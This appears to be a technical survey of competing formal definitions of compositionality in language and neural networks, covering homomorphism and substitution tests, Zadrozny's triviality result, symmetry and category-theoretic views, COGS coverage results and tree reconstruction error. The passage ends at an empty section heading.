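# Compositionality in intelligent systems: competing formal definitions and how they are measured

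## What compositionality means and what a formal definition has to settle

A whole is compositional when its parts and the way they are combined determine its meaning. Arithmetic notation is compositional, so a reader who knows the numerals, the brackets and the signs for plus and times can work out (2 + 3) × 4 without having seen it before. English is largely compositional, with exceptions such as "kick the bucket", which means "die" even though neither kicking nor buckets has anything to do with dying. Linguists appeal to compositionality to explain how people understand new sentences, and cognitive scientists have extended the idea from language to thought. Researchers in artificial intelligence try to build compositionality into neural networks or detect it in them, but they have not always meant the same thing by the word. *Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues,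 2019) attributes part of the long dispute over whether networks are compositional to these differences in meaning.

Informally, compositionality is the principle that the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its constituents determine the expression's meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) uses this version as its reference point and explains constituents through grammar rules. One rule joins "book" and "thieves" into "book thieves", another joins "book thieves" and "steal" into a sentence, and a rule's inputs are the constituents of its output. The logician Rudolf Carnap stated the principle explicitly in 1947 and credited it to his teacher Gottlob Frege. That attribution is doubtful, for reasons that Pelletier collected in *Did Frege Believe Frege's Principle?* (2001). Frege never formulated the principle himself, and he did formulate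 a "context principle", that a word has meaning only within a sentence, which most scholars think is in tension with compositionality.

### Productivity and systematicity

The usual argument that human languages are compositional starts from the fact that people can understand sentences they have never met. Someone who reads that a book thief prefers short books, because they fit better in a coat, has probably never read that sentence before but understands it at once, though the same reader would have to look up an unfamiliar word such as "lugubrious". Speakers can also keep extending a sentence they know, for example from "the horse behind Pegasus is bald" to "the horse behind the horse behind Pegasus is bald". This ability is called productivity. Some philosophers use the term more broadly, for the understanding of any new sentence, but for testing it is more useful to restrict it to the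 ability to handle expressions longer or more deeply nested than any met before.

Systematicity concerns new combinations of familiar parts, which need not be longer than the old ones. People who understand "the dog is asleep" and "the cat is awake" can generally understand "the dog is awake" too, and people who understand "the octopus ate the fish" can understand the reverse, even if they find it unlikely. Fodor and Pylyshyn made systematicity central to their case against neural networks as models of the mind in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). But systematicity may not extend to every recombination. In an example from the Stanford entry, some people who understand "within an hour" and "without a watch" may not understand "within a watch" and "without an hour". Anyone testing for systematicity therefore has to decide first which recombinations should work.

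A system could be capable of recombination but not composition. For instance, it might swap words freely within familiar sentence structures but fail as soon as sentences get longer. *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (2026) argues that tests should separate the two abilities and that treating them as one has hidden the limits of current systems.

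Neither ability proves compositionality. The argument is an inference to the best explanation, so a better explanation would defeat it. A speaker might, for example, work out "the dog is awake" partly from whole sentences they already understand, rather than from the words and the rule alone. Large language models handle new sentences very well. If they turned out to do so without any compositional processing, human fluency would be much weaker evidence for compositionality.

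### Languages, representations and behaviour

*From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) uses an example from the philosopher Gareth Evans to show that a language can have a compositional analysis that a given speaker does not use. Suppose a language has ten names and ten predicates and forms each sentence by combining one name with one predicate, which gives a hundred sentences. One speaker might know the twenty words and the rule for combining them, while another might have memorised the meanings of the hundred sentences separately. The two speakers behave identically on those sentences. But if both learn one sentence with a new name in it, only the speaker who knows the rule should understand the new name with the other nine predicates.

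"Compositional" can describe a language, the representations inside a system that uses the language, or the system's behaviour. The informal principle concerns only languages. Applying it to a neural network's internal representations requires some account of what those representations are.

A neural network consists of simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds the results, and passes the sum through a simple function such as a threshold. Training makes many small changes to the weights, each of which brings the network's output on some examples closer to the correct one. When the trained network receives an input, such as a picture of a red circle, each unit produces a number. The list of numbers from one layer, called a vector, is the network's representation of the picture at that layer. In a layer of 500 units, the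 vector has 500 numbers, and no single number has to stand for red or for circle. Russin and colleagues point out that such a distributed pattern has no natural parts. It might still have less obvious parts, for instance if the vector for the red circle were the sum of one vector for red and another for circle.

Researchers usually measure compositional behaviour with a held-out test. They divide a collection of examples in two, train the system on one portion, and score it on the other. If they divide at random, most test items will closely resemble something in training. To test for compositional generalisation, they hold back whole combinations. For example, a network might see cows and beaches separately in training, then be tested on cows on beaches. In SCAN, a widely used collection of 20,910 written commands such as "jump opposite left and walk thrice", a network must turn each command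 into a sequence of actions. SCAN's data can be divided in several ways. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) describes one division that tests productivity, in which the test commands need longer action sequences than any in training. Another tests systematicity: a word such as "run" appears only by itself in training, but the test includes it in longer commands like "run twice and jump".

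A good score on such a test is evidence about a system's behaviour, but it is risky to infer the system's representations from it. Vegner and colleagues describe a task from animal psychology in which an animal sees two matching items, such as two red shapes, and has to pick another matching pair over a mismatched one. Experimenters took success to show a grasp of "same" and "different", until later work found that some animals were responding to how much variety a set contained. Inferring representations from failure is just as risky, because a network may hold well-structured representations in one component and still fail when a later component ignores the structure.

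The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science makes a similar distinction for people. "Better late than never" can be analysed compositionally, yet speakers may well retrieve it whole from memory. An artificial model can also follow the grammar step by step while each step remains opaque. *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models* (2025) distinguishes "syntactic" compositionality, which lets an analyst break a model into smaller black boxes, from "semantic" compositionality, which lets the analyst reason about the model's behaviour without looking inside any of them.

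### Four gaps in the informal principle

Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, found four gaps in the principle when the "meanings" are patterns of activity in a network or a brain. They propose to close these gaps with a measure based on how far a representation can be compressed. The gaps are useful to know about even if one doesn't accept the measure.

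A formal definition of compositionality has to settle where the expressions come from. In English, the sentence is given before anyone asks what it means. A network layer provides only a vector, so if that vector is the meaning of a complex expression, the expression and its parts still have to be identified. A researcher can stipulate the parts (colour and shape, for pictures of coloured shapes) and check whether the vectors reflect those parts, or can try to recover the parts from the vectors. Stipulating the parts makes measurement far easier, but a low score may then show only that the researcher chose the wrong ones.

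A formal definition has to settle what structure complex expressions have, because a string alone doesn't determine it. "Big dogs and cats" can mean big dogs plus cats of any size, or dogs and cats that are all big. Linguists have evidence for how English words group together, such as which strings speakers will accept at the front of a sentence, but it is not obvious what evidence would show the structure of symbols that a theorist postulates as underlying a vector. The definition must also say how much of the structure can affect meaning. On the local version of the principle, only the meanings of the immediate constituents count, so if "book thieves" and "biblioklepts" are synonyms, "book thieves steal" and "biblioklepts steal" must be synonyms too. The global version lets the whole derivation count, so the two sentences may differ in meaning.

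The most serious gap seems to be that the principle doesn't say which meaning functions are allowed, and "determine" by itself excludes almost nothing. A lookup table that gives every combination of parts an arbitrary meaning is still a function of the parts. By that standard the words of "he kicked the bucket" determine its idiomatic meaning, though nobody would call the idiom compositional. The Stanford entry describes Crypto-English, a language exactly like English except that "Elephants are grey" and "Julius Caesar conquered Gaul" have exchanged meanings. A common test of compositionality is whether sentences with the same structure and synonymous parts always agree in meaning. If English passes this test, so does Crypto-English, even though knowing what "elephants" and "grey" mean doesn't help anyone understand "Elephants are grey" in that language. Hupkes and colleagues mention the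 extreme case of treating every expression as a single part with its own meaning, which satisfies the letter of the principle for any language. A definition with any content therefore has to restrict the function, perhaps by fixing it in advance (as addition, say) or by penalising functions with long descriptions.

A formal definition also has to settle whether compositionality comes in degrees. The principle as it stands allows only yes or no. This fits natural languages badly, because words shift their meaning with their neighbours and even idioms are partly regular. In "pull legal strings", an example from the Open Encyclopedia, "legal" keeps its ordinary meaning inside an otherwise fixed phrase. On a strict reading, a single irregular idiom would make English non-compositional, which seems wrong for a language that is mostly regular. A defender of the yes-or-no view can fairly reply that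 fixed phrases such as "a lot of" are single units and so not exceptions, but this reopens the question of what the parts are. A measure of degree seems hard to do without for trained networks, because their regularities are usually approximate.

### Three codes for four shapes

A small example illustrates these choices. There are four things to talk about, and a message consists of two digits, each 0 or 1.

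| Meaning | Code A | Code B | Code C |
|---|---|---|---|
| red circle | 00 | 00 | 00 |
| red square | 01 | 11 | 00 |
| blue circle | 10 | 01 | 00 |
| blue square | 11 | 10 | 00 |

In Code A, one digit gives the colour and the other gives the shape. Code B has a pattern too, although it looks scrambled. Its first digit gives the shape, with 0 for circles and 1 for squares. Its second digit depends on both colour and shape, so 0 means red for circles but blue for squares. If red and circle are written as 0, and blue and square as 1, the second digit is colour plus shape, with 1 + 1 counting as 0. Code C sends the same message for every object.

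*Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model* (2020) uses the same small example, with boxes instead of squares and letters instead of digits. Four objects and four possible messages allow 4⁴ = 256 codes, and 24 of these give every object its own message. The paper labels 8 of the 24 "compositional" and the other 16 "holistic". It labels the 4 codes that use one message for every object "degenerate". By these labels, A is compositional, B is holistic and C is degenerate.

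There are 8 compositional codes because there are 2 ways to choose which position carries which attribute and, for each position, 2 ways to assign symbols to values. With eight colours, eight shapes and eight symbols, the same arithmetic gives 2 × (8!)², or about 3.3 billion, compositional codes out of the 64!, or roughly 10⁸⁹, codes that distinguish all the objects. A system that picked one of these codes at random would essentially never pick one like Code A.

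The labels depend on the stipulation that each symbol should stand for one attribute, but whether that requirement is right is still in question. In code B, the values and positions of the digits also fix what the message means, although the second digit needs a less familiar reading. Code C conveys nothing, yet colour and shape trivially determine its message, because the message is always the same. A learner who has seen one example and guesses that the message never changes will be right about the other three. A formal definition has to settle which of these codes is compositional.

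The oldest formal definition requires the map from expressions to meanings to be a homomorphism, so that combining expressions and then taking the meaning gives the same result as taking their meanings and then combining those. Tree reconstruction error takes the parts as given and measures how far a system's representations are from the best approximations that a chosen operation, such as addition, can build from those parts. Researchers who study languages invented by artificial agents mostly use scores such as topographic similarity, the correlation between distances among meanings and distances among their messages. Others search a trained network for compositional mechanisms, such as vectors that bind an element to its position or subnetworks that each perform one part of a task. The compression definition calls a representation compositional to the extent that it is expressive yet can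 be described as a simple function of recombinable parts. Another definition concerns the pattern in which a system merges pieces of its input to compute an output. The behavioural definition ignores the system's internals and requires correct answers on combinations that were absent from training but whose parts were all present in it.

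## Compositionality as a map that preserves structure

The modern definition of compositionality makes the meaning of a complex expression a function of the meanings of its parts, and allows a different function for each rule of grammar. Richard Montague put it in algebraic form in 1970, and Theo Janssen, Wilfrid Hodges, and Pagin and Westerståhl later refined it. Medieval logicians had an earlier precise version. In the fourteenth century, John Buridan held that a complex expression signifies the sum of what its non-logical words signify. Pagin and Westerståhl explain in *Compositionality I* that a sum fails because "All As are Bs" and "All Bs are As" contain the same words and so would have to mean the same thing.

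### The definition

The definition starts from grammar rules. In Pagin and Westerståhl's example, a rule α joins "most" and "dog" into "most dogs", and a rule β joins "most dogs" and "bark" into "most dogs bark". Each rule accepts only some inputs, so β gives no result for "most dogs" and "dog". Montague and Janssen handled this by sorting expressions into categories, and Hodges by letting a rule be undefined for unsuitable inputs, but the choice makes no difference here. The record of which rules built an expression, here β(α(most, dog), bark), is its derivation. Strictly speaking, meanings belong to derivations, since an ambiguous string such as "big dogs and cats" has two derivations.

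A meaning function μ is compositional if, for every grammar rule α, there is an operation r_α on meanings such that

μ(α(u₁, …, uₖ)) = r_α(μ(u₁), …, μ(uₖ))

whenever the expression on the left has a meaning. Here u₁ to uₖ are the parts, α(u₁, …, uₖ) is the expression that the rule builds from them, and μ(u₁) to μ(uₖ) are the meanings of the parts. This equation is what makes μ a homomorphism. In arithmetic, suppose that α writes a plus sign between two numerals and μ gives the number that an expression stands for. Then r_α is addition, because the meaning of "2 + 3" is the meaning of "2" plus the meaning of "3".

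The operation r_α must be the same for every expression α builds, and it takes only the meanings of the parts as input, not the words themselves. The definition also assumes that every part of a meaningful expression has its own meaning.

The definition does not restrict what meanings can be. They can be numbers, truth values or vectors, so the definition is easy to apply to machine learning. Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, writes the definition as f(x) = f(x_a) * f(x_b), where x is an input with parts x_a and x_b, f is the model that turns inputs into representations, and * is the composition function. Tree reconstruction error measures how far a model is from satisfying this equation.

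### The substitution test

The test that failed to exclude Crypto-English requires that replacing parts with synonyms never changes the meaning of the whole, as long as the result is still meaningful. This requirement is equivalent to the equation for μ, although it doesn't mention operations on meanings.

The equation implies the substitution test. If the new parts have the same meanings as the old ones, r_α receives the same inputs and so returns the same output. If the replaced part is deep inside an expression, the same argument applies at each level above it.

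For the other direction, we construct r_α from the substitution test. Given meanings m₁ to mₖ, pick any expressions that have those meanings and that α can combine, and let r_α return the meaning of the combination. (If there are no such expressions, r_α can return anything.) The choice of expressions doesn't affect the result because, by the substitution test, any others that have the same meanings and that α can combine give a combination with the same meaning.

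The substitution test is useful for showing that a meaning function is not compositional, because a single failure rules out every possible operation. Zadrozny, in *From compositional to systematic semantics*, describes two grammars for decimal numerals. One adds digits on the right, so it builds 703 from 70 and 3. Its meaning operation multiplies the value of the existing numeral by ten and adds the new digit. The other grammar adds digits on the left, so it builds 703 from 7 and 03. But "03" and "3" both stand for three, and putting a 7 in front gives 703 in one case and 73 in the other. Zadrozny proved that no polynomial can serve as the meaning operation for the left-adding grammar, and the substitution test shows that no other operation can either. Both grammars produce the same strings with the same values, so whether numerals are compositional depends on how we assume they are built.

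But the test is very easy to pass at two extremes. Pagin and Westerståhl note that a meaning function is compositional if it gives every expression the same meaning, and also if it gives every expression a different meaning, because then there are no synonyms to swap. Nearly any neural network with continuous activity would therefore pass, including an untrained one, since two different inputs almost never produce exactly the same vector.

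### The triviality problem

Zadrozny proved in 1994 that any meaning function at all can be encoded in a compositional one. Take a language in which expressions combine by concatenation, so that s and t form s.t, and let m be any assignment of meanings to its expressions, however irregular. Then there is a new meaning function μ with two properties:

- μ(s.t) = μ(s)(μ(t)), so the new meaning of "s" is itself a function, which takes the new meaning of "t" and returns the new meaning of the whole.
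- μ(s)(s) = m(s), so one can recover the old meaning of any expression by applying its new meaning to the expression itself.

The construction gives each expression s a new meaning μ(s), which is a table. One row has s as its input and m(s) as its output. For every expression t, another row has μ(t) as its input and μ(s.t) as its output. Both properties then follow from the corresponding rows. However, the tables refer to one another, and the table for s even contains itself as an input. Standard set theory doesn't allow this, so Zadrozny used a variant in which sets can contain themselves and every system of equations like the one defining these tables has exactly one solution. The variant is consistent if the standard theory is.

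Zadrozny applies this to the idiom "high seas", which means open sea and has nothing to do with height. The new meaning of "high" has one row that maps "wall" to a high wall and another that maps "seas" to an open sea. This makes "high seas" formally compositional. Requiring the meaning function to be computable doesn't rule this out, because μ is computable whenever the language and the old meanings are. Zadrozny points out that one could even start from the meanings of letters instead of words.

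A simpler observation by Andreas gives much the same result without unusual set theory. If every input has its own derivation, the composition function can be defined as a lookup table in which the entry for f(x_a) and f(x_b) is f(x). Strictly, the table also needs different parts to have different representations. Otherwise, two wholes could require different values in the same entry, which is the kind of failure that the substitution test detects. But if the evaluator is free to choose the representations of the parts, as is usual when a model represents only wholes, it is easy to keep them distinct.

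In both constructions, the table does not help with new combinations. Someone who had learned the rows of "high" for "wall" and "seas" could not use them to work out what "high winds" means. Ram, Klinger and Gray (2024), in *What makes Models Compositional?*, start from the same equation and take Zadrozny's result to mean that a compositional semantics does not guarantee systematicity.

### What the theorem changes

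The theorem gets its result by replacing the original meanings, and most of the replies concern this replacement. Kazmi and Pelletier objected in 1998 that μ is not the language's meaning function, because it assigns tables where m assigned meanings. They added that the identity function, which maps every expression to itself, would do just as well, since it is compositional and anyone who has m can recover the original meaning from the expression. Westerståhl made a similar point by letting the new meaning of each expression be a pair consisting of its old meaning and the expression itself. No two expressions then have the same new meaning, so the new semantics is compositional, and the old meaning can be recovered from the pair. Westerståhl concludes that the existence of such an encoding is trivial and that nothing interesting follows from it. Pagin and Westerståhl argue that for a result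 to be interesting, the new meanings would have to agree with the old ones in some suitable sense, and they know of no proof that this is always possible.

Lappin and Zadrozny, in *Compositionality, Synonymy, and the Systematic Representation of Meaning*, reply that linguists routinely replace simple meanings with functions. Montague, for example, treated a proper name as standing for a set of sets rather than a person. Lappin and Zadrozny also deny that μ is like the identity function, because the identity function contains no information about meaning and the tables contain the old meanings. This seems right, but Westerståhl's pairs contain the old meanings too.

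Another objection is that μ can give synonyms different meanings. Lappin and Zadrozny distinguish two notions of synonymy. Two expressions can have the same meaning according to m, or they can be interchangeable everywhere without any change in meaning. They prove that expressions synonymous in both ways get the same new meaning if the construction uses an end-of-expression marker, rather than the expression itself, to retrieve the old meaning. (Westerståhl's pairs don't have this property.) Expressions that m treats as synonyms but that aren't interchangeable must get different new meanings. Lappin and Zadrozny say this is true of any compositional encoding, so requiring these expressions to have the same meaning adds a condition to the definition of compositionality.

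The two sides seem to be answering different questions. One is whether there is a compositional semantics from which these meanings can be recovered. The answer is always yes, so the question is empty, as Zadrozny says. The other is whether this meaning function is compositional for this grammar. Here the answer can be no, as it is for the numerals built from the left. In that example, μ would restore compositionality by giving "3" and "03" different meanings, but this changes the meaning function being tested. The second question is the relevant one when evaluating a neural network, because the representations are given and the evaluator isn't free to replace them.

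However, forbidding any change to the meanings would be too strict. We can repair the numerals by letting a numeral's meaning be its value together with its number of digits. Then 7 in front of "3" gives 7 × 10 + 3, and 7 in front of "03" gives 7 × 100 + 3. Few people would object to this, and logicians have often made similar repairs. For example, Pagin and Westerståhl mention that the standard semantics of predicate logic is not compositional if meanings are truth values, but is compositional if they are sets of assignments of values to variables. The number of digits follows one short rule for all numerals, while Zadrozny's tables need a separate row for each combination.

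Hodges proved a theorem that offers a more principled way to find meanings for parts. It applies when the meanings of some expressions are known and every expression in the language is part of at least one of them. The known meanings must also pass the substitution test for one replacement at a time, and swapping synonyms must never produce nonsense. Under these conditions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Compositionality*, there is exactly one way to extend the meanings to the whole language so that two expressions are synonymous if and only if swapping them never makes a difference. The meanings of the wholes therefore determine which parts are synonyms, but not what operation combines the parts or whether that operation is simple.

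### Which restrictions restore content

Zadrozny's construction depends on the freedom to choose the meanings of the parts, but one can also choose the syntax or the meanings of complex expressions. Janssen showed in 1983 that practically any assignment of meanings becomes compositional if one can replace the grammar rules. The philosopher Paul Horwich considered defining a sentence's meaning as its grammatical tree with the word meanings attached, which is compositional whatever the words mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing the philosopher Josh Dever, concludes that compositionality needs independent constraints on the syntax and on the meanings of both basic and complex expressions.

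Another option is to restrict the operations tightly enough that compositionality predicts the meanings of unseen expressions. Zadrozny calls a semantics "systematic" if its meaning function belongs to some class fixed in advance (a different use of the word from the one about new combinations). With the numerals that grow on the right, suppose the operation must be a polynomial of degree one, that is, a × (value of the numeral) + b × (new digit) + c. The values of "00", "01" and "10" then fix c = 0, b = 1 and a = 10, which determines the value of every other numeral. Without a limit on the degree, some polynomial will fit any finite list of examples, so no finite set of data could violate the restriction.

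But the restrictions can be too tight. *Compositionality in Computational Linguistics* (Donatelli and Koller, 2023) compares several kinds of program that translate sentences into formal representations of their meaning. Some use synchronous grammars, which build a tree for the sentence and a matching tree for its meaning together. These programs handle very little unrestricted text, since the two structures often don't match. Programs that allow other structures and more powerful operations do much better, and they still compute the meaning of the whole step by step from the parts. Nobody seems to have a general criterion for how much freedom to allow. Zadrozny left the choice of the class open, and a class that suits numerals will probably not suit English.

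### The three codes again

The codes for coloured shapes map objects to messages, whereas a language maps expressions to meanings, but the same equation applies. Each object's derivation is its colour and its shape, and the codes are compositional if some operation builds each message from a code for the colour and a code for the shape.

Code A preserves structure digit by digit, since the operation writes the colour's digit and then the shape's digit. Code B fails under this operation, but it satisfies the equation exactly if messages combine by exclusive-or, which compares two strings digit by digit and writes 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. Let red be 00, blue 01, circle 00 and square 11. A red square is 00 combined with 11, which gives 11, and a blue square is 01 combined with 11, which gives 10. The operation also gives the correct messages for the other two objects. Code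 C satisfies the equation under a constant operation that always returns 00.

The verdict therefore depends on which operations are allowed, and it is possible to count how many codes each choice lets through.

| Allowed operation | Codes that pass, of the 24 with distinct messages | Codes that pass, of all 256 |
|---|---|---|
| One digit for colour and one for shape, in either order | 8 | 28 |
| Exclusive-or | 24 | 64 |
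| Constant | 0 | 4 |
| Any lookup table | 24 | 256 |

All 24 codes with distinct messages pass under exclusive-or, including the 16 "holistic" ones, because a code passes exactly when its four messages combine to 00, and the four different two-digit messages always do. Passing therefore doesn't distinguish Code B from the others. This is partly because the example is so small. With eight colours, eight shapes and 64 messages, each written as six binary digits, at most 64¹⁵ (about 10²⁷) of the roughly 10⁸⁹ codes that distinguish all the objects would pass. In a larger system, an exact fit under exclusive-or would therefore be strong evidence of structure, even if the code looked scrambled.

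Code C passes in every row of the table. Under exclusive-or, for example, it passes if all four parts are 00. A map that preserves structure can still discard all the information, so a definition of this kind must also require that the messages be informative.

### Compositionality as symmetry

A related definition describes how the output changes when parts of the input are swapped, so it does not require choosing a composition function. If a system treats "jump" and "run" as interchangeable parts, then swapping the two words in a command should swap the two actions in its output and change nothing else. In symbols, f(g·x) = g′·f(x), where x is the input, f is the system, g is a swap in the input and g′ is the matching change in the output. Mathematicians call this property equivariance.

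In SCAN, if a network with this symmetry turns "jump twice" into two jumps, it must also turn "run twice" into two runs, even if "run" appeared only by itself in training. Symmetry thus guarantees one form of systematicity, but it is weaker than compositionality in other respects. A network that treated "twice" as three times would still have the symmetry if it did so for every verb. Swapping words also never makes a command longer or more deeply nested, so the symmetry does not guarantee productivity.

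Symmetry also needs a restriction on how the output may change. In Code A, swapping red and blue flips the first digit of every message. In Code B, the same swap flips the second digit, and swapping circle and square flips both digits, so Code B is symmetric too. If g′ can be any reshuffling of the messages, every code with distinct messages passes. If each swap may affect only one digit, Code A passes and Code B fails. Even without this restriction, a code that sent 01 for the blue square and 00 for everything else would fail, because swapping the colours would have to leave 00 unchanged for circles but change it to 01 for red squares.

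### Compositionality as a functor

Category theory, a branch of mathematics, generalizes the homomorphism. A category consists of objects, arrows between them, and a way of composing one arrow with another to get a third. A functor maps the objects and arrows of one category to those of another, so that composing two arrows and then mapping the result gives the same arrow as mapping each one and then composing them. It preserves structure in the same sense as a homomorphism, but the structure can be any pattern of arrows, not only grammar rules.

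*Compositional Generalization via Structural Identification in a Category-Theoretic Framework* (Maeda, Seiller and Oseki, 2026) applies this to COGS, a benchmark that tests whether models can translate new kinds of sentence into logical formulas. It gives every word an address, which lists the grammatical relations on the path from the main verb to the word. In a sentence about someone eating a cake on a table, "cake" has the address "theme" (the thing acted on), and "table" has the longer address "theme, modifier with *on*". The sentence is then a functor that maps addresses to words, and the step from the shorter address to the longer one maps to the link between "cake" and "table".

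Maeda and colleagues ask, without training a model, which distinctions one has to ignore before the training sentences license a test sentence. For example, if a noun occurs in training only as the agent, the one who acts, nothing yet licenses it as the theme. Treating agent and theme as the same address makes every word seen in one position admissible in the other. A test sentence counts as covered if, after such merging, its overall pattern of addresses matches a pattern from training and every word is admissible in its position. The table gives the share of test sentences covered as more addresses are merged.

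| Kind of generalisation (number of COGS types) | No merging | Only the last relation in an address counts | Agent, theme and recipient also merged | Words of the same class also merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb in a new construction, such as passive to active (6) | 0.88–0.90 | 0.89–0.91 | 0.89–0.91 | 1.00 |
| Deeper nesting of clauses (1) | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Noun in a new argument position (7) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
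| Modifier moved from object to subject (1) | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Word previously seen only in isolation (5) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Deeper nesting of modifiers (1) | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| All 21 types | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.96 |

These results suggest that "compositional generalisation" on COGS is several different problems. A learner that allows the same kinds of things to be agents and themes could handle nouns in new positions, but that wouldn't be enough for a word it had seen only in isolation. It would also have to treat the new word like other nouns.

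The results reveal less about meaning than the mathematics might suggest. For the calculation, Maeda and colleagues drop the ordering of the addresses, which reduces the category theory mostly to a union of word lists. Coverage shows that a combination is permitted, not that anyone could work out the right formula for it. The researchers also chose by hand which addresses to merge, so the old problem of excessive freedom returns. When they merged addresses into a few broad roles, including one for all modifiers with "in", "on" and "beside", coverage of deeply nested modifiers rose from 0.22 to 0.985. But this merger left only two sentence patterns in the training set, and Maeda and colleagues reject it as too coarse because it risks admitting nonsensical combinations.

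## Rebuilding representations from parts given in advance

A representation either satisfies the homomorphism equation or doesn't, and a trained network's will almost never satisfy it exactly. Andreas proposed tree reconstruction error (TRE), which treats compositionality as a matter of degree. TRE appears to have been the first graded measure for both vectors and discrete messages. Earlier evaluations mostly relied on manual inspection or on features specific to one task.

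### How the measure works

The evaluator must supply the parts. Andreas assumes an "oracle", a function D that assigns each input x a derivation. A derivation is either a primitive, such as red or circle, or a pair ⟨d, d′⟩ of smaller derivations. A red circle has the derivation ⟨red, circle⟩, and the derivation of a scene with two objects could be a pair of such pairs. The evaluator also chooses a composition function * and a distance δ between representations. The distance can be zero only when the two representations are identical.

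Nobody knows in advance which vector stands for red, so TRE treats the vectors for the primitives as unknowns. If ηᵢ is the vector for primitive dᵢ, the approximation f̂ builds up a representation from the bottom of the derivation:

- f̂(dᵢ) = ηᵢ for a primitive
- f̂(⟨d, d′⟩) = f̂(d) * f̂(d′) for a pair

An optimiser then looks for the vectors ηᵢ that minimise the total distance between f(x) and f̂(D(x)) over all inputs. Gradient descent can do this if the distance and the composition function are smooth enough. The TRE of an input is the distance that remains, δ(f(x), f̂(D(x))), and the TRE of a dataset is the average over its inputs. Lower scores mean a better compositional fit.

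Andreas proved that TRE is zero for every input exactly when the homomorphism equation f(x) = f(x_a) * f(x_b) holds. If the equation holds, the model's own representations of the primitives can serve as the vectors ηᵢ, and every reconstruction is perfect. Conversely, if every distance is zero, f equals f̂ everywhere, so f must compose because f̂ does by definition. This converse assumes that the parts are also inputs. When they aren't (no object is simply red), a score of zero means only that suitable vectors for the parts exist.

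The evaluator has to choose a restricted family of composition functions before the search begins, since a lookup table would always bring the error down to zero. The functions can have free parameters. For example, the evaluator can multiply the first part by a matrix A and the second by a matrix B, add the results, and fit A and B along with the ηᵢ. A high score may just mean that the evaluator chose the wrong family.

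### Scores for the three codes

We can score the codes for coloured shapes by treating each message as a pair of numbers. Let * be addition, and let δ be the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding digits.

Code A scores 0 because the four sums equal the four messages when red and circle are both (0, 0), blue is (1, 0), and square is (0, 1).

Code B scores an average of 0.5 per object. Its first digit depends only on shape and causes no error. Its second digit is 0 for the red circle and the blue square, and 1 for the red square and the blue circle. If this digit were the sum of a colour term and a shape term, the first two objects would have the same total as the other two, because each pair contains red, blue, circle and square once. The actual totals are 0 and 2, so the errors on the four objects must add up to at least 2, or 0.5 on average. Predicting 0.5 for every object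 achieves this minimum, with an error of 0.5 on each. Predicting 0 for every object also achieves it, with no error on two objects and an error of 1 on the other two. The average is therefore well defined here even though the scores of individual objects are not.

Code C scores 0, since every part can be (0, 0).

Among the 24 codes that give every object its own message, TRE with addition separates the 8 labelled "compositional" in the first section, which score 0, from the 16 labelled "holistic", which score 0.5. But of all 256 codes, 36 score 0, and 28 of these give some objects the same message. TRE measures only how well the parts predict the representations, and representations that convey nothing are easy to predict. Andreas found this in a communication game between artificial agents, where many of the low-scoring languages used one message for everything.

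The score also depends on the size of the numbers. If Code B used 0 and 0.01 instead of 0 and 1, its score would fall to 0.005 even though its structure would be the same. Andreas's experiments with vectors avoid this by using cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors and so ignores their length.

### What a low score implies about distances

A low TRE limits how far apart two representations can be. If no input has a TRE above ε, then

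δ(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ Δ(d, d′) + 2ε

where d and d′ are the derivations of x and x′. The tree edit distance Δ counts the primitives that one has to replace, add or remove to turn one derivation into the other. The result needs a suitably scaled distance. The fitted vectors for primitives must lie within 1 of one another and of the identity element (zero, for addition), and two composites can be no further apart than the sum of the distances between their parts. The proof goes from f(x) to its reconstruction, which is at most ε away, then to the reconstruction of x′, at most Δ away, and finally to f(x′), at most another ε.

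In Code B, changing a red circle to a red square replaces one part but changes both digits. If the errors are spread evenly, ε is 0.5 and the bound is 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2, which equals the distance between the messages.

There is no matching lower bound, because inputs with very different derivations can share a representation, as "2 + 3" and "4 + 1" do in a system that represents expressions by their values. A low TRE therefore doesn't guarantee a high topographic similarity.

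### Two experiments with the measure

Andreas first used TRE to follow a network during training. The network saw two images of coloured handwritten digits that shared a property, such as "digit 8 on a black background", and had to decide whether a third image shared it. The representation was the network's internal vector for the property, the primitives were attributes such as digit and background colour, the composition function was addition, and δ was cosine distance.

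The experiment tested Andreas's hypothesis that compression produces compositional representations. The hypothesis draws on the "information bottleneck" theory of deep learning, in which a network first learns to reduce its errors and then compresses its representations, discarding information about the input that the task doesn't need. Mutual information measures how much information a representation contains about the input, so it should fall during compression. Over ten training runs, TRE and mutual information both rose from low values and later fell together. Their correlation was 0.70 overall and 0.71 after mutual information had peaked.

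This fits the hypothesis, but Code C suggests another explanation. Representations that lose distinctions between inputs become easier to rebuild, so TRE could fall along with mutual information even if what remained was no better structured. Both were low at the start of training because the representations encoded little. Andreas acknowledges that the method of estimating mutual information has also drawn criticism.

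The other experiment compared TRE with human judgments of noun compounds. Andreas trained 100-dimensional vectors on 250 million words of news text, treating each compound as a single word so that it had its own vector. TRE then measured how well a sum of two word vectors could reproduce that vector. In an existing dataset, people had rated how compositional compounds were from 0 to 5, with "gravy train" near the bottom and "graduate student" near the top. The correlation between TRE and the ratings was −0.34, which is negative as expected, since a higher TRE means a larger error. The extreme cases also look sensible, with the lowest errors for "application form", "polo shirt" and "research project" and the highest for "fine line", "lip service" and "nest egg". But the correlation leaves most of the variation in the ratings unexplained. The vectors reflect which words occur nearby, and a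 compound can appear near unusual words even if its meaning is transparent.

### Additive structure in vision models

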